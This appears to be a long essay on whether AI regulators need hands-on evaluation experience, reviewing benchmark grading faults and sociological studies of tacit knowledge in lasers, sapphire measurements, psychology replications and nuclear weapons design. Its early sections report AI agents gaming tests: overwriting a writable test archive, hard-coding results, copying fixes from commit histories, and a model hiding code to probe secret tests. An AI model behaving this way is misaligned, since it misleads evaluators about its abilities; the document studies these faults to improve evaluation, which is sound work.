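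A task can also stop working after its author has checked it. Some tasks in OSWorld, a test of how well agents use a computer, rely on live websites. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's web browser section. The faults lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 points. Checking the task files alone would not reveal the problem, because only the websites had changed.

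Logs from three tests that *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* covers show that agents met other obstacles, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. The logs can't show how many of those tasks the agents would otherwise have completed. To find out, the researchers would have had to restore each run to the point of failure, fix the problem and let the agent continue, which they did not have the resources to do.

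### Credit for work the model did not do

Zhu and colleagues also found tests that were too generous. They wrote a checklist of possible faults and applied it to ten widely used tests of AI agents. Seven had flaws in their tasks or set-up, and seven had flaws in their grading. All ten fell short in how they reported results, and eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation.

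The clearest example is the airline section of τ-bench, which tests agents on customer service. In 38% of its tasks, the customer asks for something the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The grader passes these tasks if the booking records stay the same. An agent that sends an empty reply to every request therefore scores 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. In the formula, the empty-reply agent has a true rate of zero, so its whole score comes from false acceptance.

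SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, kept its tests in a password-protected archive in a folder that agents could write to. An agent could list the archive's contents and overwrite them without the password, so it could score 100% without solving anything by putting in a test that always passes. KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast code for graphics chips, checked the code only on inputs of one shape and memory layout, which inflated the share of programs counted as correct by about 31 percentage points.

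Zhu and colleagues found these faults by checking the design and code against the checklist, then ran experiments to confirm and measure them. For τ-bench, a reader could have calculated the 38% by hand from the task list and the scoring rule.

One attack in CVE-Bench, a hacking test, requires the agent to make a web application contact a forbidden server. During trial runs, agents passed this part so consistently that the team suspected a bug. They found that agents could reach the server directly over a shared internal network, without attacking the application. Closing that route lowered success rates by 10%. Someone reading the network settings might have spotted the problem, but in this case suspiciously good results prompted the search.

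### Answers the model had already seen

The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from public code that many AI developers use for training, so a model may have been trained on the official fixes. OpenAI first noticed signs of this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's engineers considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the setting from a later version of the software.

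One transcript could not show how widespread the problem was, so OpenAI tested models' memory. For each task, it had GPT-5 spend up to 15 turns trying to get GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reveal details of the official fix. All three reproduced exact details of at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the problem and the fix when given only a task's ID. The models had therefore seen some of the answers, and OpenAI found evidence that this made them more likely to succeed, but it did not estimate how many points the exposure added to their scores.

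Models can also look up answers during a test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports eight cases in which an agent doing web research tasks found the reference answer online, either in the published dataset or in a paper. In two other benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. Looked-up and invented answers get full credit in the final score, but evaluators can identify them by reading the logs.

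SWE-Bench Pro had the same problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped the test from its rankings after finding that some models had copied fixes from projects' commit histories, the record of changes to the code. Hyrax (2026), a company blog, cites figures from Cursor, which sells a coding assistant. Cursor's researchers examined transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 and concluded that in 63% of its successes it had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web. When they blocked access to the history and restricted internet use, its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

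If Cursor had marked the copied answers as failures, the score would have been about 32%. The model scored 73% in the new run, so it could apparently solve most of those tasks without copying. Reading transcripts can reveal that a model took a shortcut, but not what it would have done without it. These figures are second-hand, and Cursor has a competing model, though that model's score fell by a similar amount.

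### Three time horizons for one model

The same difficulty disrupted METR's (2026) measurement of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

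METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours).

Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, and counting it as success assumes that it could. Excluding attempts with cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR added that its prompts and the wording of its tasks may have affected how often the model cheated. It did not consider any of the three resulting figures a robust measure of the model's ability.

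METR nevertheless judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research work. It based that view on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Although METR had run the test, seen the model's reasoning and spent years on this kind of measurement, it relied partly on results reported to it by OpenAI.

Readers can see the problem because METR was open about it. If it had published only the 11.3 hours that its usual method gave, the result would have looked ordinary for a strong model. Even the wide confidence interval would not have helped, since its upper end of 40 hours is far below 270. The interval covers chance variation in the results but not doubt about what should count as a success.

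### Too few tasks for the claim

Readers can often judge sample size from the report alone. For a score *p* on *n* tasks, the margin of error is roughly 2 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the 43 hardest FrontierMath problems and 87% on the other 295, with margins of about 10 and 4 points respectively. The formula treats the tasks as a random sample of a wider field of work, so it doesn't account for bias in how they were chosen.

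The margin of error matters most when people compare small groups. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see some of its problems, but Epoch AI keeps others back. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, among the hardest problems, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 that OpenAI can see and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had kept back. This gap is in the opposite direction from what one would expect if OpenAI's access had helped, but Epoch did not consider it statistically significant. Under a standard exact test, chance would produce a split at least that unlikely about 7% of the time.

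A test with many tasks may have only a few that help measure a strong model. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR's test has more than 100 tasks, which would take people from a few minutes to a whole day. A strong model passes nearly all the short ones, so the estimate of its limit depends on the few long ones. Leaving out the cheating attempts therefore stretched METR's interval to 11,400 hours.

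One reason some scores rest on little evidence is that tests can be expensive to run. Some of the tests in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* cost thousands of dollars per model, and for most of them the researchers could afford only one run, so they had no estimate of how much the result would vary. They said so in the paper, so readers can discount small differences between models.

### How auditors found the faults

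In the table, a new run means one beyond those that produced the original score.

| Source | Test and fault | What showed the fault | New run needed to find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | FrontierMath: too few problems to compare two groups | Report | No |
| OpenAI | SWE-bench Verified: tests reject working code | Task files | No |
| OpenAI | SWE-bench Verified: models remember fixes | Results for each task and a transcript | Only to find how widespread it was |
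| OpenAI | SWE-Bench Pro: instructions and tests do not match | Task files and existing attempts | No |
| Epoch AI | FrontierMath: errors in 42% of problems | Task files, mostly private | No |
| Ansari and colleagues | Physics benchmarks: grader rejects equivalent answers | Task files and models' answers | No |
| Ansari and colleagues | CritPt: reported score far too low | New run with new reference answers | Yes |
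| Zhu and colleagues | τ-bench: empty replies earn credit | Task files | Only to confirm it |
| Zhu and colleagues | CVE-Bench: easy route to a forbidden server | Odd results in trial runs | Yes |
| *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* | Agents look up answers online | Transcripts | No |
| METR | GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on tasks | Transcripts | Only to learn what it can do honestly |

Inspecting files or logs was enough to find most of these faults. Only one, the small number of problems, was clear from a report. As with weak elicitation, the first premise holds for published reports, but a regulator could find most of the faults in the table without running the test if it obtained the task files, the results for each task and the transcripts.

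Auditors used earlier runs to decide which problems to check. OpenAI chose its 138 problems from those o3 repeatedly failed, and the physicists concentrated on questions that GPT-5.6 Sol kept getting wrong. A regulator could ask a developer for similar lists of failures. It should also ask for a sample of successes, since errors from lax grading and copied answers show up as successes.

Some faults don't appear in any kind of record. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* describes how Together AI, a company that hosts models for others, replaced the DeepSeek R1 model behind one of its services with a newer version and kept the old name. An evaluator who ran the same test before and after the switch would have unknowingly compared two different models. Neither running the test nor reading the report would have revealed the switch, unless a change in the scores made someone suspicious.

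Ansari and colleagues chose reviewers for their knowledge of physics. OpenAI chose experienced software engineers and trained them on the aims and common faults of SWE-Bench Pro before they began. Neither team chose reviewers for experience in running evaluations, although people with that experience designed the audits and selected most of the material.

Expert reading was also less reliable than it may appear. OpenAI's 2024 reviewers had the same problems and tests as the 2026 reviewers, with three engineers on each problem, and still let through at least 82 faulty ones. The 2026 reviewers had a better idea of where to look because a strong model had by then tried each problem 64 times. Reviewers can much more easily notice that a test is too strict when a working solution fails it.

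## Tacit knowledge in laboratory replication

Auditors found most of the known faults in AI tests by inspecting task files, results and transcripts. The second premise of the argument for practice is that noticing a fault is partly a tacit skill, so an experienced evaluator sees things in this material that another careful reader misses. Much of the evidence for tacit skill in science comes from sociologists who studied physicists trying to copy one another's equipment.

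### What people know but cannot tell

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, brought the idea of tacit knowledge into the study of science, mainly in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). He later summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognise a familiar face but usually can't say how.

The sociologist Harry Collins applied the idea to laboratory work. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) defines tacit knowledge as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot, or have not, set out in formulas, diagrams or instructions. A regulator can ask people to write down what they have left out, but asking doesn't help if nobody can put the knowledge into words.

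In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins sorts tacit knowledge by the reason it stays unspoken. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could explain but don't, because they want to keep it secret, lack the time, or fail to realise that the other person needs it. Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body. A cyclist balances without knowing the physics, and reading about the physics would not stop a beginner from falling off. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people pick it up by taking part in the group's life. Cycling through a particular city's traffic takes this kind of knowledge, because local habits govern who gives way to whom. Collins and Evans write in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy* that scientists in a dispute need somatic knowledge to build and handle equipment, and collective knowledge to judge the skill and trustworthiness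 of other scientists.

Evaluating an AI model takes little somatic skill because evaluators type commands and read text, although someone who has read thousands of transcripts may spot an oddity before they can explain it. Much of what evaluators leave unsaid is relational, such as which prompts they tried and dropped, or which tool kept crashing. They use collective knowledge when they decide what counts as a fair attempt or as cheating, and whether to believe another team's claim that it tried hard enough. Regulators constantly have to decide whom to believe. Collins and Evans hold that people can gain tacit knowledge only through social interaction. If they are right, a regulator's staff cannot gain that knowledge by running tests alone and need to spend time among evaluators.

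### Seven laboratories and one laser

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got beyond about half that. At that pressure, an electric current tends to collapse into a single arc instead of spreading evenly through the gas. The Canadians avoided this by using very short pulses of current that ran across the laser beam rather than along it. Physicists called the device the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric". It was small and cheap, and someone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days.

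Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied how the skill of building TEA lasers reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories, two government and five university, that had built the lasers or were trying to. He asked each to name others, then looked for any he had missed by sending a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searching grant applications and papers that cited the original work. He toured the laboratories and interviewed their staff at length, and later interviewed staff at the five North American laboratories that had helped to pass the technique on. He could easily tell whether a laboratory had acquired the skill by whether its laser worked.

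By then there was a considerable literature on the TEA laser. Yet nobody he spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone, even with access to unpublished drafts and internal reports, and several had tried. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article contains enough to show that its authors have done something, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". He added that if other people could do it, they would know as much as the authors.

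The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Four of the twelve main knowledge transfers Collins traced involved people moving for a longer period. Even after a visit, the first attempt often failed, and the learners had to call or visit again. The teachers could not tell them everything that mattered because they didn't know it all themselves. One of the laser's developers told Collins he had four conflicting theories of how it worked.

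The laboratory that supplied one design gave out equations for the curved shape of the electrodes, the metal parts between which the current flows, and left the impression that builders had to follow them very precisely. One British laboratory found the machining impossibly difficult. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both sets of electrodes worked perfectly. Collins estimated that better cooperation could have saved about six months and £2,000.

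The missing fact about the electrodes took no special skill to understand. Someone could have written "the exact shape hardly matters" in the original article, if anyone had known it at the time. Other gaps came from secrecy. The universities saw each other as competitors, and scientists commonly answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, since visitors would not know what to ask. One scientist said he had always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". Much of the knowledge that was not passed on was what Collins later called relational.

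Two findings further support the argument for practice. First, nobody learned to build the laser from a go-between who had not built one. Two people told Collins that they had tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never made the device, and had failed. Second, a member of the Canadian laboratory saw that the success of another team's laser depended on an electrical property of the transformer, which people then thought unimportant. He said that only his previous experience had enabled him to notice this. His account fits the second premise, that experienced evaluators spot things in other people's work that newcomers would overlook. But it is one man's account of his own success, and Collins did not ask how often such people were wrong.

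Collins allowed that someone might build a TEA laser from publications alone, or reinvent it without reading anything. An unusually detailed article had just appeared, with scale drawings, photographs and part numbers, and an American university was trying to build a laser from it. The team began by telephoning the authors to ask whether the stated tolerances were correct. Collins did not yet know whether the team would succeed. He also thought the laser was an unusually favourable case for his thesis, because the field was so new that scientists had not learned the relevant skills in their training. AI evaluation is new in the same way, so the laser is probably a better guide to it than an established experimental science would be.

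### A measurement that took twenty years to repeat

Collins's later study is closer to AI evaluation because it concerns a measurement. A team at Moscow State University led by Vladimir Braginsky had claimed for about twenty years that sapphire crystals had an extremely high quality factor, or Q. An object's Q indicates how long it rings after being struck. Physicists building gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a high Q because these would add less noise to the signal. The Russians reported values of up to 400 million at room temperature. Before the summer of 1999, no one outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million, and some Western scientists doubted the Russian figure.

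To measure the Q of sapphire, an experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and times how fast the vibration dies away. Energy can leak out through the thread, the clamp, friction or the remaining air, and each leak lowers the reading, while very little can raise it. Testing a model's abilities is similar, since a poor prompt or a broken tool makes the model look weaker than it is.

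In 1998 a group from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. They did not get a high Q. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and over three weeks the Glasgow group tried 20 different ways of hanging it but never got a Q above about 20 million. When they told him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that the crystal was not as good as he had said. He came back in June 1999 with another one. After a further week, the group measured a Q of over 100 million, and then a similar value in a crystal grown in America. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

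The group learned many small things from watching him. They had been pumping air out of the chamber for two and a half hours before each run, but he took about half as long, because a rougher vacuum was good enough for exploring. Instead of piano wire, he used fine Chinese silk thread, hung in a very short loop. He greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Above all, they learned patience. When several runs gave the same low value, they had been tempted to accept it as the true Q, but he would go on making tiny adjustments for days before he believed it.

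An evaluator who gets the same low score from a dozen prompts may be tempted to conclude that the model can't do the task. Collins proposed a remedy for failed replications that doesn't require visiting the original lab. Scientists should publish how hard a result was to obtain, such as how many months and failed runs it took them the first time and how many it takes them now. He called this a second-order measure of skill. The equivalent for an AI evaluation would be the number of prompts and set-ups the team tried, and how much the score was still rising when they stopped. Current reports seldom include these.

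Laboratories could also obtain high values without personal contact. Collins mentions that an Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had independently confirmed the Russian results using a tungsten wire, and that an American group had measured high values in glass by a different method.

### Five kinds of unspoken knowledge in an AI evaluation

Collins sorted the knowledge that passes between scientists during laboratory visits into five classes. AI evaluation offers an example of each, though he was not writing about it here.

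Concealed knowledge is knowledge that people withhold on purpose or leave out for lack of space. The Russians let others believe they might have special crystals developed for the military. AI evaluators sometimes conceal things for good reason, as when the AI Security Institute keeps details of its methods from companies that might game its tests. Others leave things out without good reason. In one audit, about half of the medical papers omitted the exact prompt. A regulator with legal powers can demand the concealed information.

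Mismatched salience arises when an experiment has too many features to describe and the two sides pay attention to different ones. The Russians' book included a diagram of a crystal on a very short suspension, but a reader could easily take it for a simplified sketch. In AI evaluation, only about a fifth of the papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode stated whether the mode was on. Some authors may not have thought this worth reporting. Anyone who knows the setting matters can ask about it, and a checklist can remind them to.

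People pass on ostensive knowledge by pointing or demonstrating, because words do not capture it. There are no words for the right amount of grease on a silk thread, but the Glasgow group learned to recognise it from the band the thread left on the crystal. An evaluator who reads that a model "gave up too early" may not be able to say what "too early" means. A colleague can show the difference with two transcripts, one in which the model stopped after a fair attempt and one in which it used difficulty as an excuse. A regulator's staff could learn from the same transcripts if they had access to them and someone experienced to go through them with.

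Unrecognised knowledge consists of habits whose importance nobody has noticed. During a visit, the learner copies the habit without either side realising that it matters. For example, an evaluation team may always run models in the scaffold it built for an earlier one. If different models do best in different scaffolds, as METR's preliminary results suggested, this habit could lower a new model's score without the team knowing why. METR got these results by comparing scaffolds, whereas someone who learned by working alongside the team would have picked up the habit, including any fault in it.

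Collins's last class covers abilities that people use without knowing how, such as forming acceptable sentences in their native language. He called this knowledge uncognized or uncognizable, depending on whether science will ever explain it. He saw none of it pass between the Moscow and Glasgow groups, because they already shared the language of physics. In an evaluation, a person uses it to see that a model's polite answer is a refusal, or that an essay meets every item in a rubric and still misses the point. Although this is the deepest kind of tacit knowledge Collins lists, it gives little support to the claim that regulators must run tests, since a fluent reader with some knowledge of the subject already has most of it.

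Practice in running evaluations therefore matters most for ostensive and unrecognised knowledge. Scientists make some of their unrecognised knowledge explicit as they come to understand their field better, so a later checklist may include things that take practice to notice now.

### When the right result is in dispute

Both groups of physicists could tell when they had succeeded, because the laser worked or the reading climbed to the value the Russians had reported. Collins's best-known idea, the experimenters' regress, applies when scientists don't agree on what counts as success. People normally judge an experiment competent if its result falls in the right range. When the right result is in dispute, they need a competent experiment to find it, but they can't tell which experiments were competent without already knowing it.

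A low score on a test of a dangerous ability can start the same regress. Suppose a model fails a set of hacking tasks. The developer concludes that the model lacks the ability, and a critic says that the testers did a poor job of eliciting it. The natural way to check the elicitation is to see whether it brings out the abilities the model has, but the two sides disagree about what those abilities are. A low score from a second team would not settle the matter, because the critic can make the same objection.

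A benchmark can escape the regress when the model succeeds, if someone can verify the success without first settling what the model can do. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, submitting the secret string even once proves that the model can do the task, provided the transcript shows no shortcut or lucky guess. A failure does not prove that the model can't do it, so the regress remains. In the sapphire measurement, too, only a high reading was good evidence.

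When a test fails to find an ability, testers can partly resolve the regress by running the same set-up on a well-understood or password-locked model, as METR suggested, and checking whether they find the abilities they know it has. If they miss those abilities, the set-up is too weak. Even if they find them, they still have to assume that the new model would respond to the same methods, which a critic can dispute.

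Success can also be disputed. METR had three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, and to choose between them it needed to know whether the model could have done the tasks without cheating, which is roughly what the test was meant to find out. It relied instead on other benchmarks and the general trend. Collins argued that scientists always escape the experimenter's regress by drawing on considerations from outside the experiment, including one another's reputations.

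Psychologists try to prevent these disputes by agreeing on the rules beforehand. In *Replication After Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2025) followed 16 Dutch-funded projects that set out to repeat well-known studies, mostly in psychology. They interviewed the project leaders and about 20 other researchers, and observed work in six projects. Many teams registered their plans in advance, including which results would count as a successful replication. One team debated whether 75% or 50% of participants had to behave as predicted, and chose 75% partly because reviewers might find 50% too lenient.

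Registration moved most of the arguing to before the data came in, but didn't end it. In one multi-laboratory project, some laboratories failed to meet the registered criteria. One researcher still thought the results strongly supported the original study, while another insisted on following what they had registered. The AI Security Institute likewise drafts its scoring rules in advance, which stops evaluators from moving the threshold afterwards, but someone still has to judge whether the threshold was sensible and whether the elicitation was good enough for a low score to mean anything.

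### Replications with and without expert advice

If an experiment's success depends on tacit knowledge, advice from the people who first ran it should help others replicate it. Psychologists tested this after many well-known findings failed to replicate and some of the original researchers blamed the replicators' lack of skill.

Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff (2019), in *Many Labs 4*, asked 21 American laboratories to repeat a 1994 study in which participants who had thought about their own death more strongly preferred a writer who praised the United States to one who criticised it. The organisers chose this study because they expected the effect to be real but to depend on practical know-how. They randomly assigned about half the laboratories to work out a procedure from the published article without seeking expert advice. The others followed a procedure the organisers had prepared after long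 exchanges with several of the original authors. More than 2,200 people took part.

Neither group of laboratories found the effect. Klein and colleagues therefore called the project "largely uninformative" about expertise, since good advice can't help detect an effect that doesn't exist. They did not rule out that the effect exists under other conditions. One of the original authors had said they would not run the study when the project did, shortly before and after the 2016 presidential election. The project shows only that expert advice did not help replicate this particular finding.

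*Many Labs 5*, by Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, revisited ten studies from an earlier replication project. The original authors had objected to each replication's design before data collection, and only one of the ten replications had found a statistically significant effect. The new project revised the designs, had experts formally review them, and ran the earlier and revised versions side by side, typically in six or seven laboratories per study. The median correlation was 0.37 in the original studies, 0.04 with the earlier replication designs and 0.05 with the revised ones. A correlation of 0.37 accounts for about 14% of the variation in the outcome, and one of 0.05 for about a quarter of 1%.

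This is better evidence than *Many Labs 4*, because the revisions responded to complaints the original researchers had made in advance. It counts heavily against the explanation that most of the earlier replications had failed because the replicators ignored expert advice. It is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge. After pooling all the data, Ebersole and colleagues estimated that the true effects were small, with a median correlation of 0.07, so again there was little effect for a skilled experimenter to bring out. And in both projects the advice reached the laboratories mainly as a written procedure, which Collins would expect to leave out what matters. A fair test of his claim would take an effect known to be real and compare laboratories that had only the documents with laboratories whose staff had worked beside the original team.

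Other evidence fits Collins's view a little better. *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge* examined a large replication project in psychology whose organisers had rated beforehand how much expertise each study required. Effects in the studies that needed moderate or greater expertise clustered around zero, apart from a few that were medium to large. Studies that needed little or no expertise showed no such split. Replicators may have lacked the skill for the demanding studies, but the original findings of those studies may also have been wrong more often.

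Documents can convey much of what researchers need to replicate a study. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 published claims, using the original materials where these were relevant and available, with each plan reviewed in advance. Of these attempts, 151 (55%) produced a statistically significant result in the original direction. The study was not designed to measure what personal contact adds, and the other 45% may include false claims as well as badly done replications. But unlike the feel for a greased thread, a questionnaire or an AI benchmark made of task files and code can be sent by email.

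Written methods often omit details needed to repeat an experiment. *Two years into the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative* describes a project in which several laboratories repeated each of a set of biomedical experiments using only the information in the original article. Each laboratory had to fill the gaps itself, which produced three different protocols for the same experiment.

Brenninkmeijer and colleagues largely confirmed Collins's account in psychology. The replicators at first expected to follow a recipe. One of them found the original paper very thorough, yet said that her team could not have repeated its analysis without talking to the authors. Others had to teach assistants to seem cold and strict, so that participants would feel stressed, or to stay calm while setting up an eye tracker. They taught by demonstration and practice, and one supervisor had her trainees go through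 the stressful procedure as participants first. Evaluating a model requires few of these skills in handling people and equipment, except where testers compare its results with those of human volunteers.

### From making a device work to judging a result

The laboratory studies are mostly about getting something to work, whereas a regulator has to judge other people's results. These skills may overlap, but a person can have one without the other. For example, restaurant critics who can't cook at a professional level still know when a dish is bad, though they may not know why. None of these studies compared how well people with and without hands-on experience found faults in the same set of results.

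The studies include a few cases of people judging a result. After a few days in Moscow, the Glasgow physicists became convinced that the Russian figure was right, although they had never seen a high reading and could not reproduce the figure for another year. They based this on how carefully the Russians worked and on the feeling, as the group's leader put it, that "you either trust them or you don't". They were right, so people can judge a result correctly before they can produce it themselves. But the Glasgow physicists were expert experimenters who had spent a long time failing at the same measurement, and an official without that background might have learned much less from the same visit.

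The Glasgow group also kept trusting the Russians despite evidence that should have shaken their trust. Collins remarks that if the claim had concerned something like telepathy, a string of failures followed by the news that the wrong specimen had been used would almost have counted as disproof. If the Russians had been honestly mistaken, the same trust would have kept the Glasgow group working for months on a false result. A regulator's staff who spent a week with a developer's evaluation team might come away equally impressed, and the developer would have a commercial interest in impressing them.

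One of the Glasgow experimenters also made a judgment that looks very much like spotting weak elicitation. After a run gave a slightly low Q, he looked at the band of grease on the crystal and said there had probably not been quite enough. He couldn't say exactly how he knew, only that he had a feel for it from doing the measurement before. However, he explained the low reading after seeing it, and Collins does not report whether more grease raised the Q. To show that such a feel is reliable, someone would have to ask for the prediction before the measurement.

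Only the psychologists say directly that practice changed how they read. One replicator said the work "makes you very critical of what you read". Another could no longer read an article without noticing what it left out, and said that colleagues who had never done a replication wondered why she was being so difficult. This supports the weak form of the argument, that running tests is a good way to become a better judge. But these researchers were describing themselves, and nobody checked whether their criticisms were correct. They also gained their experience by repeating other people's studies rather than running their own, which suggests that a regulator who wanted the same benefit should rerun tests that developers have already reported.

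The studies don't credit practice alone either. The Glasgow group had practised plenty on their own before Checkhov came, and that practice left them stuck at a low value. In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins wrote that would-be laser builders were unlikely to succeed without extended contact with someone who had done it, and that some failed even then. A regulator that kept its own testing team apart from other evaluators would lack that contact. Officials who talk at length with evaluators but never run a test would lack practice, though Collins and Evans later argued that such people can acquire "interactional expertise", a fluent command of a field's judgments. The laser study shows that they would make poor teachers of the craft, but it did not examine whether they can judge other people's work. Nuclear weapons designers are a closer comparison there, because they had to go on vouching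 for weapons after governments stopped testing them.

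## Nuclear weapons design and the end of testing

On 23 September 1992 the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico set off an underground nuclear explosion called Divider. Eight days later a moratorium on American nuclear tests took effect. Congress had asked for nine months, but the government renewed it repeatedly and in 1995 extended it indefinitely. The weapons laboratories still had to certify every year that the warheads in the arsenal were safe and would work. The people who made that judgment had learned to do so by designing and testing weapons, and they could no longer train successors in the same way.

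In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) questioned the common belief that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. They accepted that the published physics would survive, but argued that if design stopped and no new generation learned the designers' tacit knowledge, a country that wanted the weapons back would have to reinvent much of the craft. In that qualified sense, nuclear weapons would have been uninvented. The article, also a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), is relevant to AI evaluation because it ties the ability to vouch for a device to experience testing such devices.

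### What the designers said about their judgment

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current or retired staff of weapons laboratories, including computing specialists. Neither interviewer had a security clearance, so they asked about how designers worked rather than about the features of particular weapons.

By the late 1980s designers relied heavily on computer simulations, which they called codes. A modern code had between 100,000 and a million lines and was based on well-established physics. Even so, designers told the sociologists that they could not predict an explosion from physical laws alone. The codes left out major pieces of physics, and one interviewee estimated that they explained 95% of what happened at best and sometimes only half. Boosting was especially hard to simulate. In a boosted weapon, a small amount of gas undergoes fusion and releases neutrons that make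 the explosion much more powerful. Fusion starts only after the nuclear explosion has begun, so laboratory experiments reveal little about it.

Designers therefore adjusted each code to fit earlier tests and did not use a new one until it reproduced those results. A match was still weak evidence that the code was right, because the main result of a test was its yield, the total energy released, and different models could produce the same yield. One designer explained that a model might look fine in one set of circumstances and be completely wrong in another, and that nobody knew which circumstances those were. AI models can also reach the same benchmark score for different reasons, but an evaluator can read the transcripts. Weapons designers had no record that detailed, because a bomb with instruments in the places they most wanted to measure would not have worked.

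Designers filled the gap with what they called judgment. They had a feel for which parts of a code to trust, and for how a weapon would respond to temperature, age and small variations in manufacture. One designer tried to put all this into a classified textbook but gave up because the knowledge was "too dynamic". New recruits who already knew the relevant physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. They learned by working beside older colleagues, and designers with test experience reviewed their simulation results. Estimates of the number of good designers in the United States in the late 1980s ranged from about fifty to seventy.

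One of the designers' routine tasks resembles a regulator's work. The factories that made warheads inevitably nicked or scratched some parts, and throwing away or fully testing every one would have cost too much. They sent reports of the damage to the laboratories, where designers decided whether it mattered. Livermore, the second American design laboratory, handled 150 to 200 such reports a month for each weapon system. Its designers judged from the written reports, and long experience seems to have helped them do so, as the argument for practice would predict. But MacKenzie and Spinardi give no figures for how often the designers were right, and the laboratories could not have checked most of these decisions.

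The designers also had a stake in the answer, since many opposed a test ban and could support their case by saying that judgment depended on testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi replied that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. Nor did the computing specialists, who had the most to gain from claiming that the codes were enough. These are good replies, but they do not establish how large the role was. Spinardi (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons Experts*, later observed that disagreements about the content and significance of such knowledge parallel social interests. AI evaluators likewise have a professional interest in the view that only people who run evaluations can judge them.

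### Building a bomb from someone else's information

Cases where people had the documents but not the experience are a better test of the tacit element. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct Los Alamos, thought that three experienced physicists and about as many junior ones could solve the theoretical problems of designing an atomic bomb. Within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000. Most of the unexpected work was practical. An implosion bomb, for example, uses a shell of explosives to squeeze a core of plutonium or uranium until a chain reaction starts, so the team had to learn to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles and to fire many detonators at almost the same instant.

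The Soviet Union then tried to copy the result. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description. The head of the Soviet design team asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. The project took four years after Fuchs's papers arrived, slightly longer than the original American project. According to its leader, Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work.

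Britain had people as well as documents, since more than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos. Some of them helped to write a manual from memory so that Britain could copy the American bomb. They could list the components and explain the principle, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. The British could not stop the explosive castings from shrinking unevenly, and they filled the gaps with adhesive tape. Their bomb took five years to develop. Its design differed from the American one, partly because they did not want an aircraft to take off with a fully assembled weapon on board.

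American officials alleged that China later gave Pakistan the complete design of a bomb that China had already tested. The Pakistanis still needed several years to master implosion. One official reportedly compared the design to a cookbook, which doesn't guarantee a good cake on the first try.

These cases fit the claim that documents are not enough, but they don't show how much was missing. Each country also had to build an industry to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, and MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. Some of the missing knowledge may have been ordinary metallurgy and engineering that someone could have written down. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, every foreign programme's first test succeeded, which is some evidence against the view that the craft passes only from person to person.

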